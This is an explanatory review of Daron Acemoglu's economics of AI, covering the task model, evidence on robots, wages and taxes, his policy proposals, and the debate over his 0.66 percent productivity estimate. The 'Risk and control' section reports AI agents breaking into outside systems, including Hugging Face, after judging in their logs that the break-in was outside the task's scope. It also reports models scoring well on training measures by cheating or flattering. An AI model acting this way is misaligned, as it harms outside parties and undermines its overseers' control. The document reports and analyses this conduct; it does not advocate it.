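# Daron Acemoglu's skeptical economics of AI, 2019 to 2024

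## Background: how automation and new tasks affect workers

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is one of the best-known sceptics about the economic promise of artificial intelligence. Since 2019 he has argued that companies are building AI mainly to replace workers, that its gains will not spread through the population automatically, and that it will add little to productivity within ten years (at most 0.66 percent, by his 2024 estimate). These claims are independent of each other, since AI could raise output enormously and still leave most workers no better off. Acemoglu developed the economic model behind them with Pascual Restrepo, then at Boston University. With Simon Johnson, also at MIT, he wrote *Power and Progress* (2023), a history of who gained from new technology and who did not.

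Acemoglu and Johnson shared the 2024 Nobel memorial prize in economics with James Robinson of the University of Chicago. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) cited their research on how institutions form and affect prosperity. The three argued that European colonisers left behind institutions that held back growth where they set out to exploit the local population, but that the population generally became prosperous where they built inclusive institutions, often in places that were poor at the time. They also argued that bad institutions last because people in power cannot credibly promise reforms that they could later undo. The economics prize was not for work on AI, unlike that year's physics and chemistry prizes, which honoured AI-related work on neural networks and on predicting the structure of proteins.

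### The task model

Economists usually describe production as combining quantities of labour and capital, with technology making one or the other more productive. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, start from tasks instead, as Joseph Zeira, David Autor and others had done before them. Making a shirt, for example, takes design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting, transport and marketing, and either people or capital (machines and software) can do each of these tasks. A welding robot moves one task from people to capital, rather than making welders better at welding or capital in general more productive.

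In the model, tasks lie along a line, from those that suit machines best on the left to those that suit people best on the right. Capital does the tasks to the left of a point *I*, the limit of what machines can do, and people do the rest, up to the end of the line at *N*. Automation moves *I* to the right, and new tasks, in which people have the advantage, move *N* to the right. In the simplest version the line always has length one, so each new task removes an old one from the left end.

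The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers. If every task takes a fixed share of total spending, it is just the length of the workers' stretch of the line:

labour share = *N* − *I*

total pay = output × (*N* − *I*)

Automation affects total pay in two opposite ways. It lowers costs and so raises output, and firms that produce more need more labour for the tasks that people still do. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the productivity effect. But automation also reduces the range of tasks that workers do, which is the displacement effect. Total pay can rise or fall, but the labour share has to fall, and in their model it does so even if spending can shift between tasks. New tasks always raise the demand for labour, because they have a productivity effect and also expand the range of tasks that workers do, which is the reinstatement effect. How a change in total pay divides between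 wages and jobs depends on factors outside the model, such as how readily people leave work when wages fall.

In an invented example, sixty workers do six of ten tasks and machines do the other four, with each task taking a tenth of spending. Output is worth 100, so the workers earn 60 in total, or 1 each. Machines then take over one of the workers' tasks, and labour's share of output falls from 60 to 50 percent. If the machines are so much cheaper that output rises to 130, the workers earn 65, or about 1.08 each. If the machines are only slightly cheaper and output rises to 102, the workers earn 51, or 0.85 each. Suppose a new task for people then replaces one of the machines' tasks and raises output from 102 to 105. Labour's share returns to 60 percent, and total pay rises to 63.

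Output would have had to reach 120 for the workers to break even on the automated task. That is hard to achieve, and it gets harder as workers have fewer tasks left. If they had two tasks out of ten and lost one, output would have to double for them to break even.

This is why Acemoglu worries more about mediocre machines than about brilliant ones. He calls the mediocre kind "so-so automation", meaning technology just good enough for firms to adopt, which displaces workers but saves little. The productivity effect comes entirely from the cost saving, which is small when the machine is not much better than the workers and they were already good at the task or paid little. Acemoglu and Restrepo give automated customer service as an example, and in 2019 they thought that several uses of AI might be so-so automation too. The same machine can therefore help workers in one country and hurt them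 in another, because replacing a worker saves a lot where labour is scarce and wages are high.

Other kinds of progress look much less threatening to workers in this model. If a machine gets faster at a task that machines already do, no worker loses a task, and the higher output raises the demand for labour. So the model implies that technology's effect on workers depends on the mix of automation and new tasks, not that technology in general is bad for them.

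### Seventy years of American labour demand

In the nineteenth-century United States, new tasks helped offset the effects of automation on workers. As horse-powered reapers and harvesters spread, the labour share of income in agriculture fell from 33 percent to 17 percent between about 1850 and 1870, but demand for labour in the whole economy rose. Activity moved from farming into industry, which paid a larger share of its income to workers. Industry's labour share also rose, from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890, as factories and offices created new kinds of work.

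To see whether something similar happened after the Second World War, Acemoglu and Restrepo broke down the growth of total pay per head of population in the United States. One part comes from growth in output per head, their measure of the productivity effect. Two other parts, both small, come from shifts between industries with high and low labour shares and from changes in the prices of labour and capital. They attribute the rest to changes in who or what does the tasks.

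| Percent a year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of total pay per head | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| Productivity effect | 2.4 | 1.54 |
| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47 | +0.35 |

In the four decades before 1987, automation was substantial, but new tasks offset the displacement almost exactly. After 1987 displacement sped up and reinstatement slowed down, causing a net loss in labor demand of 0.35 percent a year, or about 10 percent over the whole period. Manufacturing fared worst, with displacement of about 1.1 percent a year. Total pay per head hardly grew after 2000.

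Growth in total pay slowed by nearly 1.2 points a year. Slower productivity growth accounts for almost 0.9 of that, and the worse balance between displacement and reinstatement for about a third of a point. On these figures, workers lost more from slow economic growth than from machines taking over their tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo think the two are connected, since new tasks raise productivity and so-so automation barely does, but the decomposition cannot establish this.

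"Automation and New Tasks" estimates displacement indirectly, from changes in each industry's labour share. It removes the change that the prices of labour and capital would explain, then averages the remainder over five years. A negative average counts as displacement and a positive one as reinstatement. This assumes that an industry either automates or creates new tasks within a five-year period, but not both. Where an industry did both, the two partly cancel and the method understates each.

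A more serious assumption is that markets are competitive and firms hire until another worker is just worth the wage. If employers gained more power to hold down pay, or firms raised their prices further above their costs, the labour share could fall without any new automation, and the method would count the fall as displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge the problem and leave it to other work.

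Acemoglu and Restrepo offer some evidence for their interpretation. Industries with more robots, more routine jobs or more automated equipment tended to show larger shifts against labour, and industries with more new job titles and new occupations tended to show shifts in its favour. But each of these measures alone accounts for only 8 to 18 percent of the variation between industries. Offshoring is also associated with shifts against labour, so it probably explains some of the "displacement". Still, explaining the same labour shares without any movement of tasks would require productivity gains several times larger than the United States has recorded. It is therefore hard to rule out a role for task changes, though their exact size remains uncertain.

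### Robots and local jobs

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) ran a more direct test by studying what happened where one automation technology, the industrial robot, was introduced. Industrial robots work without an operator, and firms can reprogram them for jobs such as welding, painting and packing. Between 1993 and 2007, American firms added about one robot for every thousand workers.

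The study covers the 722 commuting zones, or local labour markets, that make up the continental United States. It measures each zone's exposure to robots by combining the local mix of industries with the number of robots per worker that each industry added. Exposure is high in a town full of car plants and almost zero in one full of insurance offices.

Simply comparing such towns could mislead, because a recession in Detroit would affect both jobs and the decision to buy robots, and a strong union might too. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used robot adoption by the same industries in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, all ahead of the United States in robotics, to pick out the part of American adoption that came from better technology. They also found that the zones later most exposed to robots had not already been falling behind between 1970 and 1990.

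One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a zone's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages by 0.77 percent, compared with zones that had no exposure. The drop in employment amounts to about six jobs lost per robot, including jobs in shops, construction and personal services that disappeared because local people had less to spend.

The national effect is smaller, since cheaper goods and higher profits benefit people elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that robots reduced employment by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent nationally, or 3.3 jobs per robot and about 400,000 jobs in all. These figures should be treated more cautiously than the local ones because they depend on a model of trade between zones and on outside estimates, such as that a robot cuts the cost of a task by about 30 percent. The effect of robots is also modest compared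 with other shocks. Rising imports from China, for example, had about two and a half times the local effect on employment.

It is unclear how far the study's results generalise, because a single industry weighs so heavily in them. The share of local employment in car making explains 67 percent of the differences in exposure to robots between zones, so anything else that hit car towns in those years could distort the result. However, separate estimates of the effect of robots in car making and in other industries were similar. The study also found that investment in computers, or in capital generally, was not associated with job losses. This fits the task model well, because in that model the harm comes from transferring tasks from workers to machines.

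### Countries where total employment did not fall

Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, applied the same approach to Germany, which uses far more robots per worker than the United States. They found no fall in total employment, because new jobs in services offset the manufacturing jobs lost to robots. The manufacturing losses were about half as large as in the American study. In an earlier version, *German Robots*, Südekum, Dauth and colleagues estimated that each robot eliminated two manufacturing jobs, or roughly 275,000 in total between 1994 and 2014.

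Dauth and colleagues found that few German workers lost their jobs directly to a robot. Factory workers tended to stay with their employer, often moving to new and better-paid tasks. Mostly young people adjusted, by starting their careers in services instead. But workers who had to leave their plant lost a good deal of income. Total employment can therefore stay the same while many people's work changes. The study reports both displacement and new tasks, much as the model describes them.

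Evidence across countries is similar. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, in *Robots at Work* (2018), compared industries in seventeen countries from 1993 to 2007. They estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth. They found no significant fall in total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of it shrank. A productivity gain of that size suggests that robots in general are not so-so automation, though some uses of them may be.

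Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that labour scarcity may explain why the United States is different. Germany, Japan and South Korea are ageing quickly and running short of the middle-aged workers who do most factory work, so firms there use robots for jobs they would struggle to fill. The saving is large, and so is the productivity effect. American firms had more workers available and less to gain from replacing them. This explanation follows from the model, and there is some evidence that ageing leads firms to adopt robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that demographic differences account for much of the variation in robot use between countries. It is more of a conjecture that ageing also explains the better results for workers in those countries.

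Dauth and colleagues point to another factor, union strength. Within Germany, they found displacement mainly in areas where unions were weak. If weak unions are the reason, the outcome depends on workers' bargaining position as well as their number, and the same robots could harm workers less in a country with different labour institutions, whatever its age structure.

### Automation and wage inequality

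Automation may also change who earns what, so total employment is only part of the question. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into about 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and place of birth. They estimated how much of each group's work automation had taken over since 1980. The estimate was high for groups whose members did routine tasks in industries where automation was cutting the labour share. They then compared these estimates with the change in each group's wages.

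The groups that lost the most tasks also fell furthest behind in pay. According to the robotics news site Robohub, Acemoglu said that task loss alone explains 50 to 70 percent of the change in inequality between groups from 1980 to about 2016. His examples of so-so automation include self-checkout machines and call-centre systems. Such technologies take tasks away from particular workers but add little to productivity, which helps explain how wage gaps could widen so much while productivity grew so slowly.

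The 50 to 70 percent figure is about gaps between groups. It does not mean that automation lowered the average wage, and it leaves out inequality among people of the same age and education, where the German study found most of the effect. In that study, robots affected workers with and without degrees in much the same way. The large gap opened between factory workers who stayed at their plant and similar workers who had to leave.

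## The case that AI is being developed in the wrong direction

In the task model, workers gain or lose from new technology depending on how much of it automates existing tasks and how much creates new ones. In *The Wrong Kind of AI?*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) concluded that nothing reliably pushes companies towards a good balance between the two.

*The Wrong Kind of AI?* begins with the claim that AI is a platform with many possible uses. Software that finds patterns in pupils' answers can grade homework so that a school needs fewer teachers, or it can show a teacher which pupils are stuck and why. The paper then claims that companies have mostly chosen to automate. The published version (2020) attributes stagnating demand for labour, rising inequality and slower productivity growth to this bias towards automation, and argues that AI is heading the same way.

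Acemoglu and Restrepo's examples of AI that would create tasks come from schools, hospitals and factories. Software that tracks how each pupil responds to a lesson could let teachers design individual programmes, which would probably require more teachers with a wider range of skills. Nurses and technicians with good diagnostic software could offer care that only doctors offer now. Augmented reality, which overlays instructions or measurements on what a worker sees, could let people do precision work alongside robots. In 2019 these were mostly possibilities. They make it plausible that AI could create tasks, but don't show how much AI of this kind companies could profitably build.

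### Why markets might choose too much automation

Economists usually trust markets to put money where it does most good, but Acemoglu and Restrepo make an exception for innovation. According to *The wrong kind of AI?* (2019), a summary from the German labour economics institute IZA, an inventor collects only part of the benefit of an invention because other companies copy it and build on it, so the most profitable research may not be the most useful. This alone could explain why there is too little innovation, but the other reasons are needed to explain why so much of it would go into automation.

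Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that AI may be developed in the wrong direction partly because employers ignore the value of a job to anyone else, although people in work may be happier and a society with plenty of jobs may be less unequal. Another reason is lock-in. Once one approach to AI is ahead, researchers train in it and companies build on it, so each of them does better by improving it than by starting on a rival, even one with more long-run promise. Acemoglu and Restrepo also blame the outlook of the large technology companies, which employ few people for their size and build their business around automation. Finally, creating new tasks takes more coordination than replacing workers, because new tasks need new skills. For example, few schools will buy software for individual lessons if no teachers can use it, and few teachers will learn to use it until schools have bought it.

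This is an argument about incentives. According to IZA, Acemoglu and Restrepo saw no compelling reason to expect the right balance between kinds of AI, but they found "no definitive evidence" that money was going to the wrong kind. That is a large concession. To show that money was misdirected, they would have had to compare the social benefit of a dollar spent on automation with that of a dollar spent on creating tasks, which they did not do.

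### Taxes on workers and machines

Taxes are the easiest of these reasons to measure. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, compared US taxes on labour and capital. Brown's summary for MIT's business school puts the average rate on labour at 25 percent over the last few decades. The rate on capital (equipment, software and buildings together) fell to 5 percent in the 2000s and 2010s. It had been about 15 percent in the 1990s, according to the Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers*. According to Brookings' *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation?*, one reform the three economists consider is cutting back bonus depreciation, a rule that lets businesses write off much of an investment at once.

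Suppose a worker can do a task for $20 and a machine can do it for $22. Without taxes, the firm keeps the worker. If taxes add 25 percent to the cost of the worker and 5 percent to the cost of the machine, the worker costs $25 and the machine $23.10, so the firm automates. The firm saves $1.90, but the task now uses $22 of resources instead of $20.

Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that optimal taxes would raise employment by 4.02 percent and the labour share by 0.78 percentage points. If such a large change is not feasible, they find that smaller reforms could still raise employment by 1.14 to 1.96 percent. In that case, they would also tax automation itself. They reason that this tax would stop the use of machines that barely outperform the workers they replace, so the country would lose little output.

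The Tax Foundation, a think tank, objects that this ignores the other useful work supermarket cashiers can do once self-checkout frees them. The objection is right if they quickly find work of similar value. But in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, employment is already too low, and some displaced workers stay out of work. A more important limitation for AI is that the low tax rate on capital applies to software that creates tasks for people as well as to software that replaces them. The tax gap is therefore good evidence of a bias towards machines over workers, but weaker evidence that companies are developing the wrong kind of AI.

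### Productivity gains that did not reach workers

In *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson challenge the belief that higher productivity eventually raises wages, which they call the "productivity bandwagon". They argue that productivity gains raise wages only if firms want more workers after the new technology arrives and workers can claim a share of the value they add, either because employers compete for them or because they can bargain.

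The first condition can fail even when productivity rises sharply, because firms hire based on what one more worker would add, not on average output per worker. Acemoglu and Johnson retell an old joke about a factory of the future that employs a man to feed the dog and a dog to keep the man away from the machines. Output per worker in this factory is very high, but a second worker would add nothing.

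Early industrial Britain is one of their main historical cases. Machines took over cotton spinning in the late eighteenth century, and cheap yarn at first made handloom weavers prosperous through the productivity effect, since more yarn meant more cloth to weave. Then weaving also moved into factories. Weavers' earnings fell by more than half in the early nineteenth century, and mill owners hired many women and children at lower pay. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated in *Engels' Pause* (2009) that output per British worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Workers had little power to resist because Parliament banned unions from 1799 to 1824 and made breaking machines a capital offence in 1812.

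Acemoglu and Johnson give two reasons why wages caught up after about 1840. Railways and engineering created new kinds of work, from building locomotives to running stations. Workers also gained power as Parliament extended the vote, regulated factories and, in 1871, gave unions legal protection.

The history fits their account, but it also fits other explanations. Much of the fall in weavers' pay came before power looms were common. Britain had about 2,400 of them in 1813, compared with some 200,000 handloom weavers, so overcrowding in the trade and weak bargaining power must have caused much of the early decline. Allen also explains the long delay in wage growth differently. He argues that high profits paid for the investment that eventually raised wages, and that wages would have caught up even without a shift in political power.

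*The Economist* attacked the book on different grounds in August 2026, in an article calling Acemoglu "oddly unconvincing". Maia Mindel, an economics blogger who defends some of Acemoglu's work and admits to not having read the book, describes the criticism in *Extraordinary Machine*. The magazine complained that Acemoglu and Johnson dwell on elites and victims and play down the more important fact that technology has made the average person many times richer. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that people are far better off than their ancestors, but dispute that this happened automatically. Wages also stayed nearly flat for sixty years, which is longer than most people's working lives, so the prosperity of 1900 did not help someone working as a weaver in 1820.

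### Choosing a different aim

Acemoglu and Johnson think that when technology could develop in several directions, the most persuasive people often choose which one it takes. Their example is Ferdinand de Lesseps, the French promoter of the Suez Canal, whose success convinced investors that he could also dig a sea-level canal through Panama. The company went bankrupt in 1889, after about 20,000 workers had died. They see a similar process in AI, where a few founders and investors have persuaded governments and the public that machines that match human abilities are the natural goal.

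Acemoglu and Johnson write that "nothing about" the direction of technology "is inevitable". Businesses often reply that competition forces them to automate. *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, a critical review by the University of Toronto economist Gans, finds their book convincing on this point. Companies in countries with stronger labour institutions make different choices, and many of them compete well in world markets.

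Acemoglu and Johnson want developers to pursue "machine usefulness" instead of machine intelligence. They call a machine useful if it makes people better at their existing work, gives them new tasks or better information, or connects them with others they can trade or work with. One example is the computer mouse, which came out of Douglas Engelbart's work in the 1960s on extending what people could do with computers.

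Gans disagrees with the book about how companies will use AI. He argues that AI is usually profitable only when a company reorganises around it, so firms will adopt it where the gain is large and not for so-so automation. He also sees no evidence that managers ignore the long-term value of experienced staff. His first point is convincing for hospitals or factories, where reorganising is expensive. It is less convincing for a customer-service chatbot, which a company can switch on for very little money, because so-so automation spreads when adoption is cheap.

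A deeper problem is whether anyone can tell in advance which technologies will create tasks. Avi Goldfarb, also at Toronto, noted in slides published by Microsoft (2024) that Acemoglu and Johnson seem to want "to change the objectives" of the people who build AI. Goldfarb has argued with Gans and Ajay Agrawal that those objectives are a poor guide to a technology's effects. Navigation software automated the knowledge of streets that taxi drivers had spent years acquiring, which let many other people drive for a living. The effects of AI on radiology were also hard to predict. AI experts once advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, but demand for radiologists rose, as Acemoglu and Johnson themselves report.

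Acemoglu and Johnson's best reply is renewable energy, which shows that governments can redirect a technology. Subsidies, regulation and carbon taxes shifted research towards solar and wind power, and costs fell steeply. But officials can know in advance that a solar panel will burn no coal, whereas the same language model may replace one company's junior lawyers and let another company's paralegals take on new work. The objection is therefore strong against any plan to approve some AI products and discourage others, but much weaker against removing the tax gap, which requires no forecast about particular products.

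### Pro-worker AI and how to get it

Acemoglu, Johnson and David Autor, another MIT economist, tried to be more specific in a February 2026 paper, *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*. MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI, explained* summarises their definition as AI that expands what workers can do and makes their skills and judgement more valuable. They distinguish five types of technology, and only the type that creates new tasks is unambiguously good for workers. A tool that only speeds people up can leave a company needing fewer of them, and one that lets novices do experts' work lowers the value of expertise. By contrast, software that flags hazards and interprets equipment readings can let a data-centre technician take on harder problems.

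Under this definition, much of what companies advertise as "augmenting" workers might not be pro-worker. The definition also makes pro-worker AI harder to identify, because AI qualifies only if it raises demand for human expertise, and that depends on how employers and customers respond.

Acemoglu's policy proposals have changed somewhat over the years. *Power and Progress* proposes breaking up the largest technology companies, taxing digital advertising, reforming taxes on labour and capital, and subsidising technology that helps workers. Acemoglu and Johnson are unenthusiastic about a universal basic income because they think it accepts a future in which most people have little to contribute. In a July 2026 essay that Huxiu published in Chinese as *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会*, Acemoglu kept the advertising tax and called for equal tax rates on labour and capital. He also called for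 public funding for demonstration projects and a market in which experts can sell high-quality data. According to the Dhaka Courier, his 2026 programme with Autor and Johnson adds antitrust enforcement and would give workers intellectual-property rights over their expertise.

Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026) defended Acemoglu against The Economist but called his proposals "all too vague". In *The Nobel laureate who cowrote ‘Why Nations Fail’ warns U.S. democracy won’t* (Angelo 2026), the policy analyst Adam Thierer objected that innovation itself produces the better jobs. This is partly consistent with the task model, in which new tasks also come from innovation, but in that model too few of them arrive without help. The slowdown in new tasks after 1987 is some evidence for that.

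Noah Smith, an economics blogger, thinks that Acemoglu's recent work undermines the case for steering away from automation. In a 2026 paper with Autor and others, Acemoglu found that places with lower birth rates had faster wage growth, and attributed this to companies automating when young workers are scarce. Smith asks how automation can raise wages there when Acemoglu says elsewhere that it lowers them. The task model allows both, depending on how scarce workers are. But Smith has a point about Acemoglu's public warnings of "excessive automation". If scarcity makes automation beneficial, those warnings apply to some labour markets much more than others, and ageing countries may have little reason to limit automation.

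### Risk and control

Acemoglu worries more about AI systems that do what their owners want than about systems that escape human control. In "Harms of AI" (2021), he argued that unregulated AI could weaken competition and privacy, push down wages and damage democratic debate. Privacy can suffer even when the technology works as intended. When one person shares data, a company also learns about similar people, which makes their own data less valuable and gives them less reason to protect it. As a result, everyone may share more than they would have chosen together. Acemoglu acknowledged that there was no conclusive evidence that the harms he listed were imminent or large.

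That year he also told newspaper readers to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence" and focus on present harms. Scott Alexander, a blogger who takes the danger of superintelligence seriously, replied in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* that present harms are not evidence against later ones, just as today's wildfires don't make future famines less likely. Alexander is correct, but Acemoglu's economic case does not depend on the claim that Alexander disputes.

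Acemoglu returned to the subject after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into outside systems in 2026. *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (Acemoglu, 2026) argues that the agents had not become too intelligent to control. Companies train models by trial and error to score well on measures such as user satisfaction and completed tasks, and a model can score well by cheating or flattering. In one case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents had reasoned in their logs that this was outside the task's scope, but that the task was otherwise impossible.

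Acemoglu suspects that the method of training makes this worse. Companies repeatedly adjust one large model for coding, law or mathematics instead of building separate tools, and each round may distort the model's behaviour elsewhere. He calls the result "a brittle house of cards", though he concedes that nobody can be sure because outsiders can see so little. He also compares it to a car with a fine engine but faulty steering and brakes. This comparison introduces the Norwegian version, *Forvrengt intelligens på KI-fronten* (Agenda Magasin, 2026).

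Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, answered that a system can be both superintelligent and distorted. AI safety researchers have long worried about this combination, in which a very capable system pursues a badly specified goal. Gans is right, because faulty training explains why an agent might misbehave but doesn't limit how capable it can become, and greater capability makes a badly trained agent more dangerous.

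They also disagree about the remedy. Gans describes Acemoglu as wanting to confine AI to safe domains, much as laboratories contain pathogens. Acemoglu and Todd Lensman had made a formal case for caution in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). Suppose that using a technology everywhere this year would bring a benefit of 10 but carry a one-in-ten chance of a harm of 200, and that waiting a year would reveal whether the harm would occur. Going ahead loses 10 on average. If the technology is twice as productive and the harm grows in proportion, going ahead loses 20 on average, so a more powerful technology can justify slower adoption. In their model, it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up as evidence of safety accumulates. Companies move faster than that because they do not bear all the harm.

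Gans objects that restrictions would stop experiments and leave the remaining ones to a few insiders. He thinks most current uses of AI would never have appeared under such restrictions, and that societies can learn to manage AI's faults as they manage people's. His objection challenges the basic model's assumption that people learn about the danger simply as time passes. If they learn mainly by using the technology, restricting it also delays the knowledge that would justify lifting the restrictions. But learning from mistakes works only if the mistakes are small enough to recover from, and Gans is optimistic that they will be but offers little evidence.

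Acemoglu's other answer is that the public should have a say. In the exchange with Gans, he argues that if AI will change every part of life, as its developers claim, a democracy cannot leave its direction to experts and companies. Kasy (2022), in *Democratic control of the means of prediction*, applies the same idea by asking who sets an AI system's goal, who owns the data and who does the training. Mindel points out that "the people" disagree about what technology is for. Democracies settle tax rates and competition law despite such disagreements, and most of Acemoglu's proposals are policies of this kind, but voters have much less practice deciding what a model's training should reward.

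## How the estimate of a 0.66 percent gain was calculated

Walsh, in *A new look at the economics of AI*, cites two of the best-known forecasts of AI's economic gains. Goldman Sachs predicted that AI would add 7 percent, or $7 trillion, to world GDP over ten years, and the consulting firm McKinsey put the gain at $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimated a far smaller gain for the United States. He found that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP), the output from a given quantity of labour and capital, by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percent a year.

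### Hulten's theorem

The calculation relies on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. In the form Acemoglu uses, it is a single multiplication:

TFP gain = GDP share of the tasks affected × average cost saving in those tasks

Suppose bookkeeping accounts for 2 percent of GDP and new software makes it 10 percent cheaper. Doing the same bookkeeping then takes fewer resources, which frees the rest for other uses. The freed resources are worth 10 percent of 2 percent of GDP, so TFP rises by 0.2 percent. Even a large improvement in one activity has little effect on total productivity if that activity is a small part of the economy.

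The theorem holds only for small changes, so it suits a forecast of modest effects better than a forecast of enormous ones. It counts only the savings on bookkeeping that firms already do. If bookkeeping became 90 percent cheaper, firms would find many new uses for it, and the theorem would miss those benefits.

The formula also assumes competitive markets, in which the price of a resource equals what it could produce elsewhere. For this to hold, the bookkeepers who are no longer needed have to find other work worth their old wage. If some of them stay unemployed, the country gains less than the firms save, and the formula overstates the gain. The tax gap between labour and capital has the same effect, because part of what a firm saves by automating may be tax rather than resources.

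### One formula, two answers

Acemoglu's estimate uses four numbers. The first two give the share of GDP that AI will affect. 20 percent of work is exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do it or speed it up substantially, and using AI will be profitable in 23 percent of that work. The other two give the cost saving. AI cuts labour costs by 27 percent where firms use it, and labour makes up 53.5 percent of the cost of the tasks.

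share of GDP affected = 0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046

cost saving = 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.144

TFP gain = 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent

Acemoglu estimated a gain of 0.71 percent in the draft he circulated in April 2024, because he put labour's share of costs at 57 percent. The journal *Economic Policy* published the final version in 2025.

In *AI and Growth* (2024), the French economists Aghion and Bunel used the same formula with inputs based on their own reading of the research and got 6.8 percent, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate. The last column of the table starts from Acemoglu's numbers and changes one input at a time to theirs.

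| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | TFP gain over ten years if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of exposed tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| All four together | 0.66% | 6.8% | |

Exposure accounts for more of the gap than any other input, but not all of it. The formula multiplies its inputs, so moderate disagreements about three of them are enough to produce a tenfold difference. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows the two calculations alongside 2026 scenarios by Anton Korinek and colleagues, and lets readers try their own values.

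### How much work is exposed

Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from data in *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which had human raters and the language model GPT-4 judge 19,265 tasks from O\*NET, the US government's database of what people in each occupation do. A task counted as exposed if access to a language model, or to software built on one, would at least halve the time a person needs to do it equally well. The raters did not have to decide whether AI would replace the worker or help them.

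By these ratings, a language model alone would speed up about 15 percent of American workers' tasks. With software built on top of the model, the share rises to between 47 and 56 percent. One example is a legal research tool that looks up real cases instead of relying only on the model's training data.

Acemoglu's figure is much closer to the share of tasks exposed to a language model alone than to the share exposed with added software. That is hard to justify in a ten-year forecast, since ten years is ample time to build the software. If the exposed tasks' share of GDP is similar to their share of all tasks, using 47 to 56 percent raises the TFP gain to between 1.6 and 1.9 percent. Acemoglu already allows for limited adoption by assuming that AI will be profitable in only 23 percent of exposed tasks. This covers the caveats from Eloundou and colleagues, who warn that a technically possible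 use may never become a real one and don't forecast when firms will adopt AI.

Aghion and Bunel take their 60 percent from a study by Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities that jobs require instead of individual tasks and found exposure of about 60 percent in the United States and 68 percent in Britain. This method can count a job as exposed because it draws on memory or reading, even if AI could not take over any particular task. The study also did not measure shares of GDP, so Aghion and Bunel have to assume that these would be similar. Another task-by-task study, by Paweł Gmyrek and colleagues, found only 18.5 percent in rich countries, which supports Acemoglu. The best case for a higher number is therefore in Acemoglu's own source, whose estimates with added software come close to Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent.

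### How much of it pays

The 23 percent comes from *Beyond AI Exposure*, a 2024 paper by Svanberg, Li and colleagues on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They identified 414 tasks in American businesses that involve looking at something, such as checking products for defects. They asked people who knew the work how accurate a replacement system would have to be, estimated the cost of building one that good, and compared that cost with the wages the system would save.

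"Beyond AI Exposure" gives the example of a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking whether ingredients have gone bad is about 6 percent of their work, so a camera system could save at most around $14,000 a year. Building and maintaining the system would cost far more. Across all businesses, only 23 percent of the wages paid for vision tasks went to tasks that would be cost-effective to automate.

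Acemoglu applies this figure to all exposed work, although vision tasks account for only 1.6 percent of American pay. The figure also assumes costs at the time and that each firm builds its own system. Svanberg and colleagues estimate that if one system could instead serve every business nationwide with the same task, automation would already be cost-effective for tasks that make up 88 percent of vision wages.

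Some of the same researchers later refined the model in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026). They let firms automate part of a task and leave the rest to people, which is often cheaper because the last few points of accuracy cost the most. They found that automation would be cost-effective for work that accounts for about 11 percent of vision wages if each firm had its own system, and 99.6 percent if the whole economy shared one. In Acemoglu's formula, these figures would give TFP gains of 0.3 and 2.9 percent.

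Language models are closer to the shared case. A company that wants help drafting emails can rent the same model as everyone else, whereas the bakery would have to train its own. Svanberg and colleagues accept that language skills carry over between settings better than visual ones, and that firms often have plenty of text to train on. They still expect many uses to need costly adaptation, such as teaching a model about a company's products. So 23 percent is probably too low for routine writing but may be reasonable for specialised work.

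Aghion and Bunel object mainly that the 23 percent stays fixed for ten years while AI gets cheaper. Computing costs have been falling by about 22 percent a year. Aghion and Bunel apply that rate to a chart by Svanberg and colleagues, which shows how falling costs make more automation profitable, and get about 50 percent within ten years.

Aghion and Bunel are right that costs will fall, but the chart shows what happens when the cost of the entire system falls, including data and engineers' time as well as computing. Svanberg and colleagues had already assumed that computing would get 22 percent cheaper each year, and they expect the slowest-falling costs to determine how fast the total falls. Even with free data, free computing and minimal engineering, they found that automation would be worthwhile for tasks that account for only 49 percent of vision wages when each firm automates alone.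 Aghion and Bunel's 50 percent is therefore more plausible as a guess about shared language models than as a forecast from the vision study.

Firms also do not adopt everything that would be profitable. Svanberg and colleagues cite inertia, resistance from workers and reluctance to share data. So 23 percent may be a better forecast of what firms will do by the mid-2030s than of what would be profitable for them.

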